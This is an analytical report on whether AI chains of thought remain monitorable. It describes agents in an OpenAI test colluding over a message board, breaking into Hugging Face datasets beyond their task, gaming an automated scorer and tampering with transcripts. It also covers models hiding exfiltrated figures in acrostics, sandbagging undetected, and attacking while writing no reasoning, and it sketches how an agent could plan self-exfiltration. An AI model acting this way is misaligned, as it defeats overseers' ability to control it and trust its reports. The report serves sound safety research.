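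This result depends on a looser standard of faithfulness than Anthropic's. In METR's invented example, a clue reads "7 + 8 * 2". The model writes that it saw in a dream that it should multiply 8 by 2, then adds 7 to 16 and answers 23. The source it gives is false, but an overseer can clearly see what it did.

METR also built an automated detector that saw the problem and the model's reasoning, but not the clue. It caught 99.3 percent of the runs that used a clue and cleared 96.2 percent of those that didn't. It did about as well with clues that the model could use without writing out its reasoning, so even reasoning the model didn't need to write revealed a lot about whether it had used a clue.

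The detector's results are impressive, but it is not a finished safeguard. Suppose one run in 1,000 is bad. In 100,000 runs, the detector would catch 99 of the 100 bad ones and raise about 3,800 false alarms, so only about one alarm in 39 would be real. That is tolerable if the system can easily make the model try again, as Korbak and colleagues suggest, but much less so if a person has to investigate every alarm. Using a clue in a mathematics problem is also a mild stand-in for sabotage. METR had to write an unnatural prompt to get the models to use the clues reliably, because without it Claude 3.7 Sonnet ignored many of them more than 85 percent of the time.

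That problem has made it harder to repeat the test on newer models. Claude Opus 4 used the clues so rarely that the results were less informative than before, according to Anthropic documentation quoted in *Hint-based CoT faithfulness evals still mostly work*. The post argues that Anthropic gave up on the method too soon.

In May 2026, Li, Yang and colleagues revived the objection with a different kind of test in *When Reasoning Traces Become Performative*. They examined the internals of nine open-weight models to estimate, at each step, how much probability the model already gave to the correct answer. They then checked whether the text had reached that answer. The internal estimate and the text agreed on 61.9 percent of steps. In 58 percent of the mismatches, the internal answer had already settled, but the model kept writing what looked like deliberation.

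Much of that writing seems to have been padding. When Li and colleagues cut the text off at one of these steps, the models' accuracy was 7.8 percentage points higher than with a cut at a random step. AI judges given only the text couldn't reliably identify the padding.

This is strong evidence against reading a chain of thought as a step-by-step record of the model's thinking, but when the model settled on its answer usually doesn't matter for detecting sabotage. Unnecessary checking does no harm if the plan appears earlier in the text. The method counts a probability of 30 percent as commitment, which is a low bar, although the results held for thresholds from 10 to 50 percent. The models had at most 32 billion parameters, so they are a poor guide to whether the effect is stronger or weaker in frontier models.

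One of their findings fits the necessity argument less well. Writing improved accuracy most on the tasks where the text tracked the model's internal answer least closely (the correlation was −0.42). If the text were simply the model's working memory, one might expect the opposite. Much of the correlation comes from a single planning benchmark, so it may not generalise, but it suggests that writing can help with a task without showing when the model settled on its answer.

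METR has the stronger argument about monitoring, because an overseer can learn a great deal from an account that is incomplete or even partly false. But the critics are right that a reassuring chain of thought is weak evidence of safety, especially for behaviour that takes little planning.

### Reading the agents' reasoning after the Hugging Face attack

In July 2026, people had to use chains of thought to investigate a real incident. OpenAI was running ExploitGym, a test in which agents try to break into software through a specified weakness. Many of the tasks were unintentionally impossible. The ExploitGym paper estimates that about 30 to 40 percent of the target programs can't be broken into that way. Agents that were supposed to be isolated from one another found a way to communicate and looked for ways to cheat. About 1,200 of them used a shared message board, and about 700 joined an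 attack on Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets.

OpenAI let two METR employees and Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research work at its offices for six days. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), published in August, draws on more than 70,000 messages and files from the board and about 1,300 transcripts that include the agents' raw chains of thought.

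The messages and actions were enough to show that the agents had cooperated and what they had attacked, and the reasoning helped to explain why. The investigators concluded that the agents broke into private datasets mostly to find out how the automated scorer worked so that they could fool it. An outsider who saw the break-ins would probably have assumed that they wanted the answers to their tasks. The agents recognised that the attack was unethical and outside their task, but they joined because they thought it would help the group cheat and because they were inclined to help their "peers". In the discussion of *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning* on the forum LessWrong, a commenter quotes the reasoning of one agent that called the activity malicious and stayed out.

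The reasoning was also useful because the record of the agents' actions was not fully reliable. About 7 percent of the transcripts contained false entries that agents had made while testing ways to tamper with them. The false entries METR found were small and obvious, and in one case the agent wrote in its next piece of reasoning that the trick had worked. In the cases METR saw where agents wrote about why they tampered, their stated aim was to deceive the automated scorer, not people.

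Much of this came from propensity. An agent may need to write to plan a complicated intrusion, but it doesn't need to note that the intrusion is out of bounds. The investigators learned what the agents knew about their own misconduct because the agents happened to mention it. A future model could carry out the same attack without mentioning that it was out of bounds.

Many of the transcripts ran to millions of tokens, so AI agents did most of the reading, using about $400,000 in computing credits from OpenAI. These agents ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, the same model as about 5 percent of the attackers. They made mistakes that the investigators sometimes took a while to notice, and they tended to adopt the point of view of whichever agent they were reading about. METR couldn't rule out that the reading agents had been deliberately misleading. Even people who read passages themselves often found them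 hard to interpret without a lot of context.

The inquiry also doesn't show that reading chains of thought would have stopped the attack, because it didn't cover OpenAI's safeguards. The investigators saw the reasoning only because OpenAI invited them in, and the company let them publish no more than thirty passages verbatim. Another LessWrong commenter argued that investigators should have the kind of access and editorial independence that the US National Transportation Safety Board has after an accident, and that the law should require it for serious incidents if companies won't volunteer it.

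The agents worked hard to change the record of what they had done, but showed no apparent interest in changing their chains of thought, even though a scorer with the full transcript could have read those too. METR isn't sure why, but one possible explanation is that OpenAI tries not to train on chains of thought, so the agents had learned not to worry about what a scorer might find there. If that's right, much of what the investigators learned depended on a training decision that OpenAI could reverse.

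## How training makes written reasoning less informative

OpenAI has tried to keep to that decision since it built its first reasoning models. Pachocki (2026), in *An Alien Mind*, argues that a model whose reasoning goes unscored has nothing to gain by hiding bad aims there. Overseers can then watch whatever extra ability the model gets from reasoning in writing, though not what it can do without writing. Pachocki, who is OpenAI's chief scientist, says the company hid the chain of thought from users of o1-preview, its first reasoning model, mainly to protect the text from later pressure to supervise it. (OpenAI also wanted to stop competitors from training on it.)

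The essay came out in September 2026, and it concedes that the rule no longer protects as much as it did. OpenAI's tests show that the company can rely on CoT monitoring less and less. Pachocki gives three reasons:

- Models increasingly mix their reasoning with tool use and with messages to people and other AI systems. Developers have to supervise many of these exchanges, which blurs the boundary around the unsupervised text.
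- Models are getting better at thinking about their own reasoning and manipulating it.
- Better pretraining has made models much more capable even when they write no reasoning at all.

He doesn't think these problems are necessarily insurmountable, but he expects doubts about monitoring to hold back AI progress more and more.

### What OpenAI measured

Two months later, Pachocki and colleagues published OpenAI's study of what causes the decline. The answer matters to the company because monitorability is a core part of its safety cases, the structured arguments it uses to show that its systems are safe enough. The study measured how pretraining, architecture, RL and model-generated data each affect two proxies for monitorability.

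A rise in either of two proxies is a warning sign that a model's chain of thought (CoT) may become less informative. The first is no-CoT capability, which is how hard a task the model can do without writing out its reasoning. The harder the task, the more the model could leave out of its text. The second is CoT controllability, which is how often the model can change its written reasoning when told to. A model that can do this more often could better disguise what it does write.

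The study found that a base model (one that has only been pretrained) reasons better without a chain of thought if it has lower perplexity. Some architecture changes have the same effect. RL and model-generated data can increase controllability. Инк, a Russian business magazine, reports that the study followed OpenAI's models from GPT-5 to GPT-6 Astra and also attributes part of the decline to efforts to save computation.

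Pachocki and colleagues call the proxies imperfect, with good reason. A model that could solve a problem silently may still write everything down, and a model that can avoid a word on request may never use that skill to hide anything. According to Инк, the models with more control over their reasoning were no better at evading monitors in some of the tests. If control doesn't help a model evade a monitor, a rise in control gives little reason to trust the monitor less.

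The proxies are still worth taking seriously because they can give a warning before any model has tried to deceive its overseers, whereas a direct test needs some misbehaviour to detect. Another reason is that the proxies and the direct tests both show a decline for OpenAI's newest model.

### How well models control their own reasoning

The usual test of controllability is CoT-Control, which researchers at OpenAI and several universities published in March 2026. A model gets a problem from an existing benchmark and an instruction about its reasoning, such as to answer a genetics question without using the word "chromosome" in its chain of thought. The score is the percentage of chains of thought that follow the instruction.

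According to The Decoder's *AI models can barely control their own reasoning*, most models scored below 10 percent at following instructions about their reasoning, although the same models scored between 37.8 and 69.3 percent when the instruction concerned their final answer. When told to avoid "XOR" in its reasoning, GPT-5.2 used it several times, wrote that it had made a mistake, and then used it four more times. Telling models that someone was monitoring them raised their scores by at most four percentage points. Prompts that the researchers had optimised to increase control hardly worked on new kinds of instruction.

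Press reports disagree about the number of tasks and the highest score. The Decoder gives more than 14,000 tasks and a highest score of 36.1 percent, for Claude 3.7 Sonnet. Shivam's *Future AI models may lie to appear safe in tests* gives more than 13,000 tasks and a highest score of about 15.4 percent. Both put the lowest score at 0.1 percent, and in both accounts models controlled their reasoning much less well than their answers.

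OpenAI described this as a reassuring limitation and began to publish the score with each new frontier model. The score stayed low enough to be reassuring for about six months. Financial Express' *AI can explain how it ‘thinks’* reports that, on chains of thought of roughly 1,000 tokens, GPT-5.5 Thinking scored 1.7 percent, GPT-5.6 Sol 16.1 percent and GPT-6 Astra 60.9 percent.

The two OpenAI studies seem to contradict each other about how RL affects controllability. In March, the researchers found that controllability fell more than tenfold during RL with verifiable rewards (RLVR), in which a mechanical check scores the answer. In November, Pachocki and colleagues reported that RL can increase controllability.

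Both can be right if the effect depends on what the RL rewards. RLVR rewards only the answer, so a model gets no credit for wording its reasoning as someone asked. Models also tend to reason for longer as this training continues, and CoT-Control found that they have less control over their reasoning when it is longer or the problem is harder. *Monitorability as a Free Gift* (2026) argues that RLVR can make reasoning easier to monitor without anyone aiming for it.

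Frontier developers now use RL for much more than problems with checkable answers. They train agents to follow detailed instructions over long tasks, and to write to people and other agents in ways that a grader approves of. A model that learns to choose its words carefully in that setting may carry the skill into its reasoning. This explanation is an inference, and the models whose scores rose steeply also differ in pretraining and in many other ways. But they all went through a great deal of RL, so heavy RL doesn't guarantee low control.

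### Grading the reasoning itself

The most direct way to make a chain of thought less informative is to let it affect the model's reward. Baker and colleagues tried this at OpenAI in 2025, in the study where they had caught models writing "Let's hack". They used a monitor to read a coding agent's chain of thought during training and reduced the agent's reward when its reasoning revealed cheating. A little of this training made the agent more capable and better behaved. With more of it, the agent kept cheating but no longer revealed this in its reasoning.

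In a hypothetical example, the same penalty can first encourage honest work and later encourage hidden cheating. Suppose an agent earns 1 point for passing a test, and it always passes if it cheats but passes only 30 percent of the time if it works honestly. A monitor subracts 1 point whenever the agent's reasoning mentions cheating. Cheating openly earns 0 points, working honestly earns 0.3 on average, and cheating without mentioning it earns 1. Early in training, the agent almost never cheats without mentioning it, so the penalty mostly pushes it towards honest work. Once the agent has happened to cheat silently a few times, training reinforces silent cheating instead.

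Developers can avoid this by not grading the reasoning, but some have graded it by mistake. In *Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL*, OpenAI disclosed that it had scored the chains of thought of some of its models during RL, though not those of GPT-5.5. It found no clear loss of monitorability in the affected models, but it couldn't rule out effects that are harder to measure. OpenAI still expects enough pressure of this kind to damage monitorability, so it kept its policy against grading reasoning and began improving its internal processes to prevent a repeat. Anthropic also disclosed in 2026 that an error had given the code that assigns rewards access to models' reasoning in part of their RL training.

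Redwood Research's *A review of "Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL"* largely accepts OpenAI's conclusion. The reviewer judged that the evidence removed 80 percent of the extra concern he would otherwise have had about deploying the affected models. For example, if news of the accidental grading had raised someone's estimated chance of a hidden problem from 5 to 10 percent, OpenAI's evidence would lower it to 6 percent.

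The remaining concern, which is hard to rule out by testing, is that a model might have learned to leave out one kind of thought in situations that nobody built a test for. OpenAI's monitorability tests measure how often a monitor notices things the testers already know about, so such a model would still pass.

Developers can repair some of the damage. Bakker and Anwar (2026), in *Monitorability Is Trainable*, propose an extra stage of training that rewards a model when its reasoning is informative about its own output. They measure this by mutual information. If X is the prompt, R the reasoning and Y the output, the quantity is

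I(R; Y | X) = H(Y | X) − H(Y | X, R)

where H is entropy, a measure of uncertainty. Suppose a reader who has seen only the prompt thinks a model is equally likely to comply or refuse. If the reasoning then settles the matter, it has supplied one bit of information. The training needs no labelled examples and no monitor, so the model isn't learning to satisfy a particular overseer.

Bakker and Anwar tried this on three models whose reasoning had become less monitorable for different reasons. One had been trained against a monitor, one had learned to compress its reasoning, and one had been trained on synthetic documents. Monitorability improved in all three. The method also helped monitors predict unsafe responses from the reasoning of models that had not become less monitorable.

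This is encouraging, but it doesn't make grading the chain of thought safe. The method rewards reasoning that predicts the output, and a sabotaged program can follow predictably from reasoning that never mentions sabotage. It also puts optimisation pressure on the chain of thought, which OpenAI's rule is meant to prevent, although the pressure is towards saying more. And someone has to know about the damage before they can check whether the repair worked.

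### Grading what a model tells others

A developer that doesn't grade a model's reasoning still has to grade its answers, for example to keep it from insulting customers. Korbak and colleagues warned that grading answers can also change the reasoning. If graders mark down every answer that admits to cutting a corner, training makes such admissions less likely in answers, and may make them less likely in the chain of thought too.

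With a chatbot, the boundary between reasoning and output was easy to find because the model thought first and then answered. An agent may think for a while, send half a plan to another agent, read the reply, run a program and go back to thinking. If the developer checks the messages between agents for harmful requests, as it probably should, it also grades the planning in those messages. This is the blurred boundary in Pachocki's first reason, and it becomes less clear the more agents work in teams.

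Nobody has published a good estimate of how much damage this does. Pachocki offers it as one of several causes and doesn't say how much it contributes. The effect would be hard to isolate in a frontier model, because the same RL run that teaches an agent to write acceptable messages teaches it many other things.

A developer could partly fix this problem by having one model do the thinking and a separate model write the messages, so that grades for the messages never change the thinking model's parameters. But running two models costs more, and the separation doesn't help when the thinking model has to share its plans with other agents. A developer could also grade fewer messages, but it would give up a direct way of teaching agents to behave well towards one another.

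### Pressure to be brief

Every token of reasoning costs money and makes the user wait. Инк points out that longer reasoning can add a lot to the bill for a company handling millions of requests. A developer can reduce this cost by penalizing length during RL.

Suppose a correct answer earns 1 point and every 1,000 tokens of reasoning subtract 0.05. A model that reasons for 8,000 tokens and is right 90 percent of the time averages 0.5 points. If it cuts its reasoning to 2,000 tokens and is right 80 percent of the time, it averages 0.7. Training will favour the shorter reasoning even though it leads to fewer correct answers.

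A length penalty most strongly discourages words that don't help the model answer, such as the Hugging Face attackers' remarks that their actions were out of bounds. It would probably remove such remarks well before it removed an agent's technical notes.

*Monitoring Monitorability* (OpenAI, December 2025) reported that longer reasoning is easier to monitor. Shortening the reasoning loses this advantage. Overseers have less to read, and the model has more control over what they read, because models control short reasoning better than long reasoning.

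The length penalty is probably the easiest of these pressures to reverse. A developer can drop it from the next round of training, and the compressed model in Bakker and Anwar's experiments became easier to monitor again without being retrained from scratch. But firms may not want to drop it, since shorter reasoning costs less and customers see no difference in the product.

### Learning from earlier models' text

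Developers often prepare a base model for RL by training it on long examples of worked reasoning, as *Monitorability as a Free Gift* describes. Earlier models can write these examples far faster than people can. Developers also train on other text that AI systems wrote for training, and they unintentionally include more AI writing because ordinary web pages now contain plenty of it.

The November study found that model-generated data can increase controllability. One plausible reason is that most of this data is polished text that models wrote to follow instructions. A model that learns to reason by imitating it may treat its reasoning more like an answer, and CoT-Control showed that models control their answers much better than their reasoning. Another possibility is that the data includes discussions of chains of thought and the people who monitor them, from which a model could learn what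 a monitor looks for. Neither explanation has strong evidence yet.

Training a model on an earlier model's transcripts can also pass on the effects of old mistakes. If a developer accidentally graded the earlier model's reasoning, the new model could pick up the altered style even though its own reasoning was never graded. A developer who searched the new model's training code would find nothing wrong.

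A developer can leave suspect transcripts out of its next training set if it recorded where they came from. AI-written text on the web is harder to keep out, and there is more of it every year. Bakker and Anwar's success with synthetic documents suggests that further training can undo some of the effect on a model that has already learned from such text.

### Better pretraining

Pretraining reduces a model's need for written reasoning, even if no one trains the chain of thought directly, because it rewards work the model does internally. People seldom write down all their working, so a model that predicts their text has to supply the missing steps. For example, a textbook may state that 17 × 23 is 391 without showing the multiplication. During pretraining, the model can't write out the multiplication before predicting "391", so to give that answer a high probability, it has to remember the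 product or compute it inside its layers.

OpenAI's *Perplexity and Intelligence*, an essay by Pachocki, notes that chain-of-thought (CoT) reasoning greatly increases what a model can do but doesn't reduce its perplexity. Perplexity therefore reflects no-CoT capability, meaning the abilities a model has before it starts to reason in writing. But perplexity is an average over tokens, most of which are easy to predict without any reasoning, so a given improvement in perplexity doesn't correspond to a fixed number of extra silent reasoning steps.

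OpenAI measures perplexity on its internal code, which it keeps out of the training data. GPT-3.5 had a log-perplexity of about 0.99, GPT-4 about 0.91, and a recent model that began to produce major results in mathematics about 0.76. The geometric mean of the probability assigned to the correct next token therefore rose from 37 percent to 40 percent and then to 47 percent. These differences compound over longer text, so over 100 tokens, a model at 0.76 assigns the real text about three million times the probability that a model at 0.91 does.

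Comparisons like this depend on both models dividing text into tokens the same way. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, raises the concern that OpenAI changed its tokenizer after GPT-4 and may not have corrected for the change. Comparing models from different companies is even harder because their test data also differ.

*Hillclimbing perplexity is bad for chain-of-thought monitorability* (draganover, December 2026) gathers evidence that a base model's perplexity correlates strongly with what the finished model can do without a chain of thought (CoT). draganover asks every frontier developer to publish how its models' perplexity relates to their no-CoT time horizons, as OpenAI has done. A model's no-CoT time horizon is the length of task, measured by how long a skilled person takes, that it completes half the time when it isn't allowed to write out its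 reasoning.

A correlation doesn't prove that lower perplexity causes silent reasoning. Larger models trained on more data have lower perplexity, and their size might help them reason silently in some way unrelated to perplexity. This makes little difference to an overseer, because developers lower perplexity by training larger models on more data, so silent reasoning would increase either way.

The history of OpenAI's scores may also explain why CoT monitoring worked so well for a time. Mowshowitz thinks pretraining hardly improved in the almost three years between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, and that nearly all of OpenAI's progress in that period came from later training and the move to reasoning models. Pretraining began to improve again with GPT-5.3. If that's right, much of the encouraging evidence about monitorability comes from an unusual few years when models improved mainly by writing out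 more reasoning.

Ord suspects that the shape of OpenAI's curve is an artefact of measurement. Mowshowitz doubts this but accepts that it's possible, and OpenAI admits that its test set is small. OpenAI attributes the steep improvement in 2026 mostly to long-term investment in research and computing, with a smaller contribution from AI. It expects current ways of auditing alignment to degrade further as log-perplexity approaches 0.7, which is one reason Pachocki wants developers to agree on limits based on that measure.

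This can be consistent with the puzzle experiments of Xu and colleagues, in which an enormous increase in scale added only about four silent steps. Their puzzle had no shortcuts, and many real tasks probably do. A model that has seen thousands of similar programs can recognise what a new one needs without deriving it, much as a chess master sees a good move without working through the alternatives. Better pretraining could let models do much more useful work silently while hardly increasing the number of steps they can plan ahead. That would be fairly good news about elaborate plots, which need many steps, but bad news about simple misconduct in a domain the model knows well.

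A developer can't remove this ability from a finished model without making the model worse. It can accept the monitorability tax by training a smaller model and letting it reason for longer. It could also use a method like Bakker and Anwar's to encourage a strong model to write more than it needs to, but the extra writing would then depend on the model's tendency to write, since the task wouldn't require it.

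### Which pressures developers could remove

Developers choose whether to grade the chain of thought, and they can avoid it without giving up much. They lose a quick way to make reasoning look better behaved, and they have to check their training code as well as announce a policy. They also choose whether to penalize length, but a firm that stops doing so pays more to serve each request, so it has more reason to want its competitors to stop too. Developers choose most of the model-generated data they train on, but they have less control over what is on the web.

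Firms now sell agents that talk to customers, so developers have to grade at least some of what those agents say during training. They could, however, keep that grading further away from the agents' reasoning.

Models' control over their own reasoning seems to depend on both capability and training. CoT-Control found more of it in larger open-weight models, which suggests that some of it comes with capability. But RLVR training reduced it tenfold, a bigger change than most of the differences that capability is likely to explain. Developers could probably keep controllability low if they chose their RL tasks and data with that in mind.

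Better pretraining is the one pressure toward less informative reasoning that developers can't avoid without giving up progress, because the same ability that makes models more useful lets them do more without writing out their reasoning. A careful developer could keep its models writing out their reasoning candidly, but the models would still have less need to do so as pretraining improved. A cap on training compute would slow this but not stop it, because better algorithms and data also improve pretraining.

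## Architectures that reason with less writing, and the case of GPT-6 Astra

Training can make a model's text less informative, but a standard transformer still has to write a token before it can send a result from its top layers back to its bottom ones. Some newer designs relax or remove this requirement, which appeals to developers because written reasoning is slow and expensive. In September 2026, The Information reported that OpenAI had used one of these designs in GPT-6 Astra, its most capable model.

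### How a model can reason without writing

In latent reasoning, a model reasons in its internal numbers instead of in text. Hao and colleagues published an early version in 2024. Their model reads the prompt as usual and reaches a marker that opens its reasoning. An ordinary model would then turn the numbers from its top layer into a probability for each possible token and pick one. The latent model instead feeds those numbers directly into its first layer as the next input. It does this several times, reaches a marker that closes the reasoning, and writes its answer in words.

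A written token carries at most about 17 bits. A latent reasoning step instead passes on a list of numbers, and 2,000 numbers stored at 16 bits each can hold 32,000 bits, although a model may use only a small part of that. A few latent steps can therefore sometimes replace a long stretch of writing, with each step taking roughly as much computation as one token. Latent reasoning does not yet perform as well as written reasoning. *Does Out-of-Sight Equal Out-of-Mind in CoT Monitorability?* (Ferreira, Aziz and Titov, 2026) compared versions of the same small model on school mathematics. The model solved 61.9 percent of problems with written reasoning, about 56 percent with latent reasoning and 25.5 percent with neither.

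Recurrent depth, or looping, keeps the written tokens but lets the model do more work before each one. Information goes up through the layers, returns from a later layer to an earlier one, and goes up again before the model writes anything. Geiping and colleagues built an early example in 2025, with 3.5 billion parameters, that looped only its middle layers. Wang, Balappanawar and Zhang (2026), in *On the Chain-of-Thought Monitorability of Looped Language Models*, define the effective depth of such a model as

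L_eff = L_fixed + T × L_loop

where L_fixed is the number of layers the model uses once per token, L_loop is the number it repeats, and T is how many times it runs them. Ouro-2.6B-Thinking, a looped model from ByteDance, has 48 layers and runs all of them four times, so its effective depth is 192.

According to the newsletter Understanding AI, a model with 100 layers looped twice might reason nearly as well as one with 200 layers, while needing less memory and costing less to run. The looped model still does about as much arithmetic per token as the 200-layer one, because using a layer a second time takes as much calculation as using a new one. That is about twice the arithmetic per token of the same 100-layer model run once, so looping reduces total arithmetic only if the model writes less than half as many tokens. A firm that uses looping therefore has another reason to want short reasoning.

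### A task with a thousand steps

A standard model with 100 layers, each doing one step, needs ten passes for the 1,000-step calculation described earlier. It therefore has to write at least ten tokens, the last of which can be the answer. If the same model runs its layers twice per token, it does 200 steps for each token and needs only five tokens. If it runs them ten times, it needs only one token, the answer itself, and an overseer has no reasoning to read.

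Real models write far more than this minimum, because each token holds little and because they write text the task doesn't require. Not every layer performs a useful step, either. GPT-5.4 presumably has many more than seven layers, but it managed at most seven steps in the puzzles Xu and colleagues gave it. A second pass through the same layers may also help less than adding 100 new layers would.

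The example may make looping look too harmless, though. Subramani (2026), in *GPT-6 Astra can do a lot of multi-hop reasoning*, suggests that looping gives a model several chances to retrieve memorised facts from its early layers. Suppose a model works out in layer 60 that a question is about Serbia, but looks up capitals in layer 20. A standard transformer has to write a token before it can use layer 20 again, whereas a looped one can use it on its second pass. For questions that chain facts together, doubling the depth by looping might therefore more than double the reasoning a model can do before writing a token.

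Looping raises the limit on unwritten steps by a fixed factor. Latent reasoning removes the limit, since a model can take as many latent steps as its developer allows. People in the field use "neuralese" for the extreme case, in which a model does nearly all of its thinking in numbers nobody can read.

### Testing small models

In August 2026, Ferreira and colleagues tested whether overseers lose much when reasoning becomes latent. They used four versions of Llama-3.2-1B, a model with about a billion parameters: one that answered at once, one that wrote out its reasoning, and two that reasoned latently. They added the correct answer to some questions as a hint from the user, such as "I think the answer is 1020". Monitors had to identify when the hint changed the model's answer. Not every version initially relied on these hints. In mathematics, one latent model's accuracy fell from 55.5 to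 30.7 percent when it saw them. Ferreira and colleagues therefore trained all four versions to use the hints before testing the monitors.

Some of the monitors read text. The latent models wrote only an answer, so these monitors got either that answer or a rough translation of the latent steps into words. Another monitor was a probe, a small classifier trained on the model's internal numbers at the point where the model answers.

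The probe was the most consistent monitor, doing well on both kinds of task and for every way of reasoning. In mathematics, monitors that read written reasoning could match it, because a model that had adopted the user's answer often wrote down working that didn't lead to it. Monitors trained on translated latent steps could also match the probe in mathematics, but not on common-sense questions, where many lines of reasoning can support the same answer. Monitors of common-sense answers also got worse when the questions came from a different dataset. Ferreira and colleagues conclude that monitorability depended more on the task, and on access to the model's internals, than on whether the model wrote its reasoning down.

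This helps developers more than anyone else, because a probe needs access to a model's internal numbers, which outsiders rarely have. It also needs labelled examples of the behaviour it is supposed to catch. The investigators of the Hugging Face attack had no labelled examples of agents breaking into datasets to find out how a scorer worked, and they discovered that motive by reading. Written reasoning in the experiment was unlikely to reveal anything so unexpected, because the models were tiny and wrote only bare equations in mathematics.

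In October, Wang and colleagues published a test of looping. The number of loops in an Ouro model can be changed without retraining, so they compared the same model at its normal four loops, at six and at eight. They used eight tasks from a benchmark called MonitorBench, three of which they redesigned. In five tasks, the prompt contained the right answer, presented as the user's guess. In the other three, it contained a condition that should affect the answer, such as a preference. The researchers also ran each task under two stress tests. In one, they told the model not to mention this information in its reasoning, and in the other, they warned it that a monitor would flag any mention. A separate model judged whether the reasoning revealed that the tested model had relied on the information.

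The score accounts for how often a model would have been right without the guess. If a model gets 40 percent of questions right without the guess and 80 percent with it, at least half of its correct answers with the guess depend on it, so a monitor ought to flag at least half of those answers. If the monitor flags 30 percent of them, the score is 0.3 divided by 0.5, or 60 percent.

When the smaller Ouro model was told to conceal the guess, going from four loops to eight cut its score from 77.9 to 41.8 percent on logic, from 40.8 to 23.6 on science and from 54.4 to 43.6 on engineering. On the other five tasks, monitors that read the reasoning did about as well at every depth. Neither text length nor question difficulty fully explained the declines, and the declines had no significant link to changes in the models' success rates. In some examples, the model with more loops treated the guess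 as a check on an answer it had supposedly reached independently, or left the guess out.

Wang and colleagues also compared looped models with ordinary ones of similar size or depth, and found no evidence that the looped ones were systematically less monitorable. That comparison is noisier than the one within Ouro, because the models also differed in their training data and much else. The Ouro comparison suggests that extra loops can help a model follow an instruction to leave something out, at least on some tasks. But the Ouro models have only 1.4 and 2.6 billion parameters, and they may behave oddly at eight loops, which is twice their normal setting.

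### What OpenAI found in Astra

Most of what is known about monitoring GPT-6 Astra, a frontier model that reportedly uses looping, comes from its developer, OpenAI. The *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), published with the model on 3 September, reports a substantial decrease in chain-of-thought monitorability.

OpenAI reran the suite of evaluations it had introduced in December 2025, using monitors that were given only the chain of thought, only the model's actions and outputs, or everything. At most lengths of reasoning, Astra was harder than GPT-5.6 Sol to monitor from its chain of thought alone, and it was usually harder to monitor with everything available too. This was mainly because Astra wrote less, and it left its chain of thought empty or nearly empty more often than Sol did. Much of the gap closed when OpenAI compared longer chains of thought of equal length.

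The gap remained in two tests. One involved destructive actions. The other included a patient's opinion with a health question. The opinion shifted Astra's answers, but its reasoning gave what looked like independent grounds for them. On coding tasks that were impossible to do honestly, Astra often described its workaround as ordinary reorganisation of the code, while Sol more openly described bypassing the constraint. OpenAI doesn't regard this as clear evidence of deliberate concealment, but such descriptions make the text less useful to a monitor.

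The monitor that saw only actions did better with Astra than with Sol, but only part of the gain is reassuring. Astra's final answers more often acknowledged the influence of a hint, but Astra was also clumsier at hiding what it did. In one test, both models smuggled confidential figures out in a conference summary. Sol hid them in acrostics, captions and image data, while Astra usually put them in conspicuous encoded comments.

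These results came from ordinary conditions, in which OpenAI did nothing to encourage the models to evade monitoring. The results got worse when it did. On reasoning of 750 to 1,250 tokens, CoT controllability rose from 1.7 percent for GPT-5.5 Thinking to 16.1 percent for Sol and 60.9 percent for Astra, and the increase appeared with all eight types of instruction. In one case, OpenAI asked Astra which official was known as the "masked man on the white horse" and told it to think about anything but the question. Astra wrote in its reasoning about sunlight on a wooden desk and a ceramic mug, then gave the right answer.

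A model can also keep its reasoning from a monitor by not writing it down. OpenAI placed a vulnerable server next to a hacking task and told Astra to attack the server, since Astra seldom did so unprompted. When the prompt didn't mention monitoring, a monitor reading the chain of thought caught every successful attack. When OpenAI told Astra that a monitor could see its reasoning but not its actions, Astra wrote far less, though nobody had asked it to hide anything, and the monitor missed many more of the attacks. At the highest reasoning settings, some successful attacks contained no written reasoning at all. A monitor that could also see Astra's actions still caught all of them.

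Seeing the actions helps much less in detecting sandbagging, because a deliberate mistake looks like an honest one. OpenAI told both models to underperform on a test of dangerous knowledge, and both lowered their accuracy from 84.8 to 68.9 percent. When OpenAI also told them to avoid detection, a monitor built to detect sandbagging caught nearly all of Sol's deliberate mistakes but fewer than 11 percent of Astra's. OpenAI concludes that it probably could not reliably catch Astra sandbagging in secret.

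Astra did much worse at hiding work that takes a lot of thought. OpenAI gave it math problems that take it 1,000 to 32,000 tokens to solve, and told it to solve them secretly while writing software. A monitor that saw everything always noticed. OpenAI infers that Astra can't conceal long reasoning inside text about something else, which supports the necessity argument for tasks that need long reasoning.

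That protects overseers less than it might seem to, because much of the reasoning behind a harmful act can look harmless. An agent preparing to copy itself off a company's servers might need to work out when the backups run and which accounts can reach the storage system. It could write all of that down without revealing its plan, especially if it could reason about the copying itself without writing.

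### How much Astra can do in its head

AISI tested Astra on competition mathematics before its release, and OpenAI published the results. Astra's no-CoT time horizon was 30.9 minutes, versus 3.6 minutes for Sol. AISI warned that the figure might be too high if some of the problems were in Astra's training data. It also found that Astra wrote in a more compressed style than its predecessors, with more unclear phrases. AISI had too little time to test whether Astra could evade a monitor while working as an agent.

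Other testers got a less definite answer. *Estimating GPT-6 Astra's no-CoT time horizon* reports Astra's results on an existing suite of 37 benchmarks. Astra scored at least 98 percent on ten of them, so the suite had too few hard tasks to measure the limit of its ability. A standard fit to the 31 benchmarks with short answers put the horizon at 2.5 hours. The testers then added ten hypothetical benchmarks, with tasks lasting from 2 to 96 hours, and assumed Astra would get every task wrong. This reduced the estimate to 19 minutes, with a plausible range of eight minutes to an hour. The figure for GPT-5.5 was 3.0 minutes.

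A commenter objected that nothing in the data justified those ten zeros, and would say only that the horizon was probably above eight minutes. That seems right. The ability is also uneven across tasks. Without written reasoning, Astra scored 77 percent on one set of competition mathematics problems, compared with 39 percent for GPT-5.5, and 55 percent on the abstract puzzles of ARC-AGI-2, compared with 1 percent for GPT-5.5. It scored only 15 percent on KenKen number puzzles.

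Subramani avoided the contamination problem by making up new questions. He ran 24 prompts on both models at least 20 times each, and confirmed that neither had used any reasoning tokens. One prompt asked which element's atomic number equals the number of letters in the surname of the inventor Belgrade's airport is named after. Astra always got this right, and Sol got it right 30 percent of the time. When he replaced "Belgrade" with a description, the national capital farthest downstream on the Danube, Astra's score fell to 70 percent and Sol's to zero. When he also replaced "the Danube" with a description that started from Einstein's birthplace, Astra scored 20 percent.

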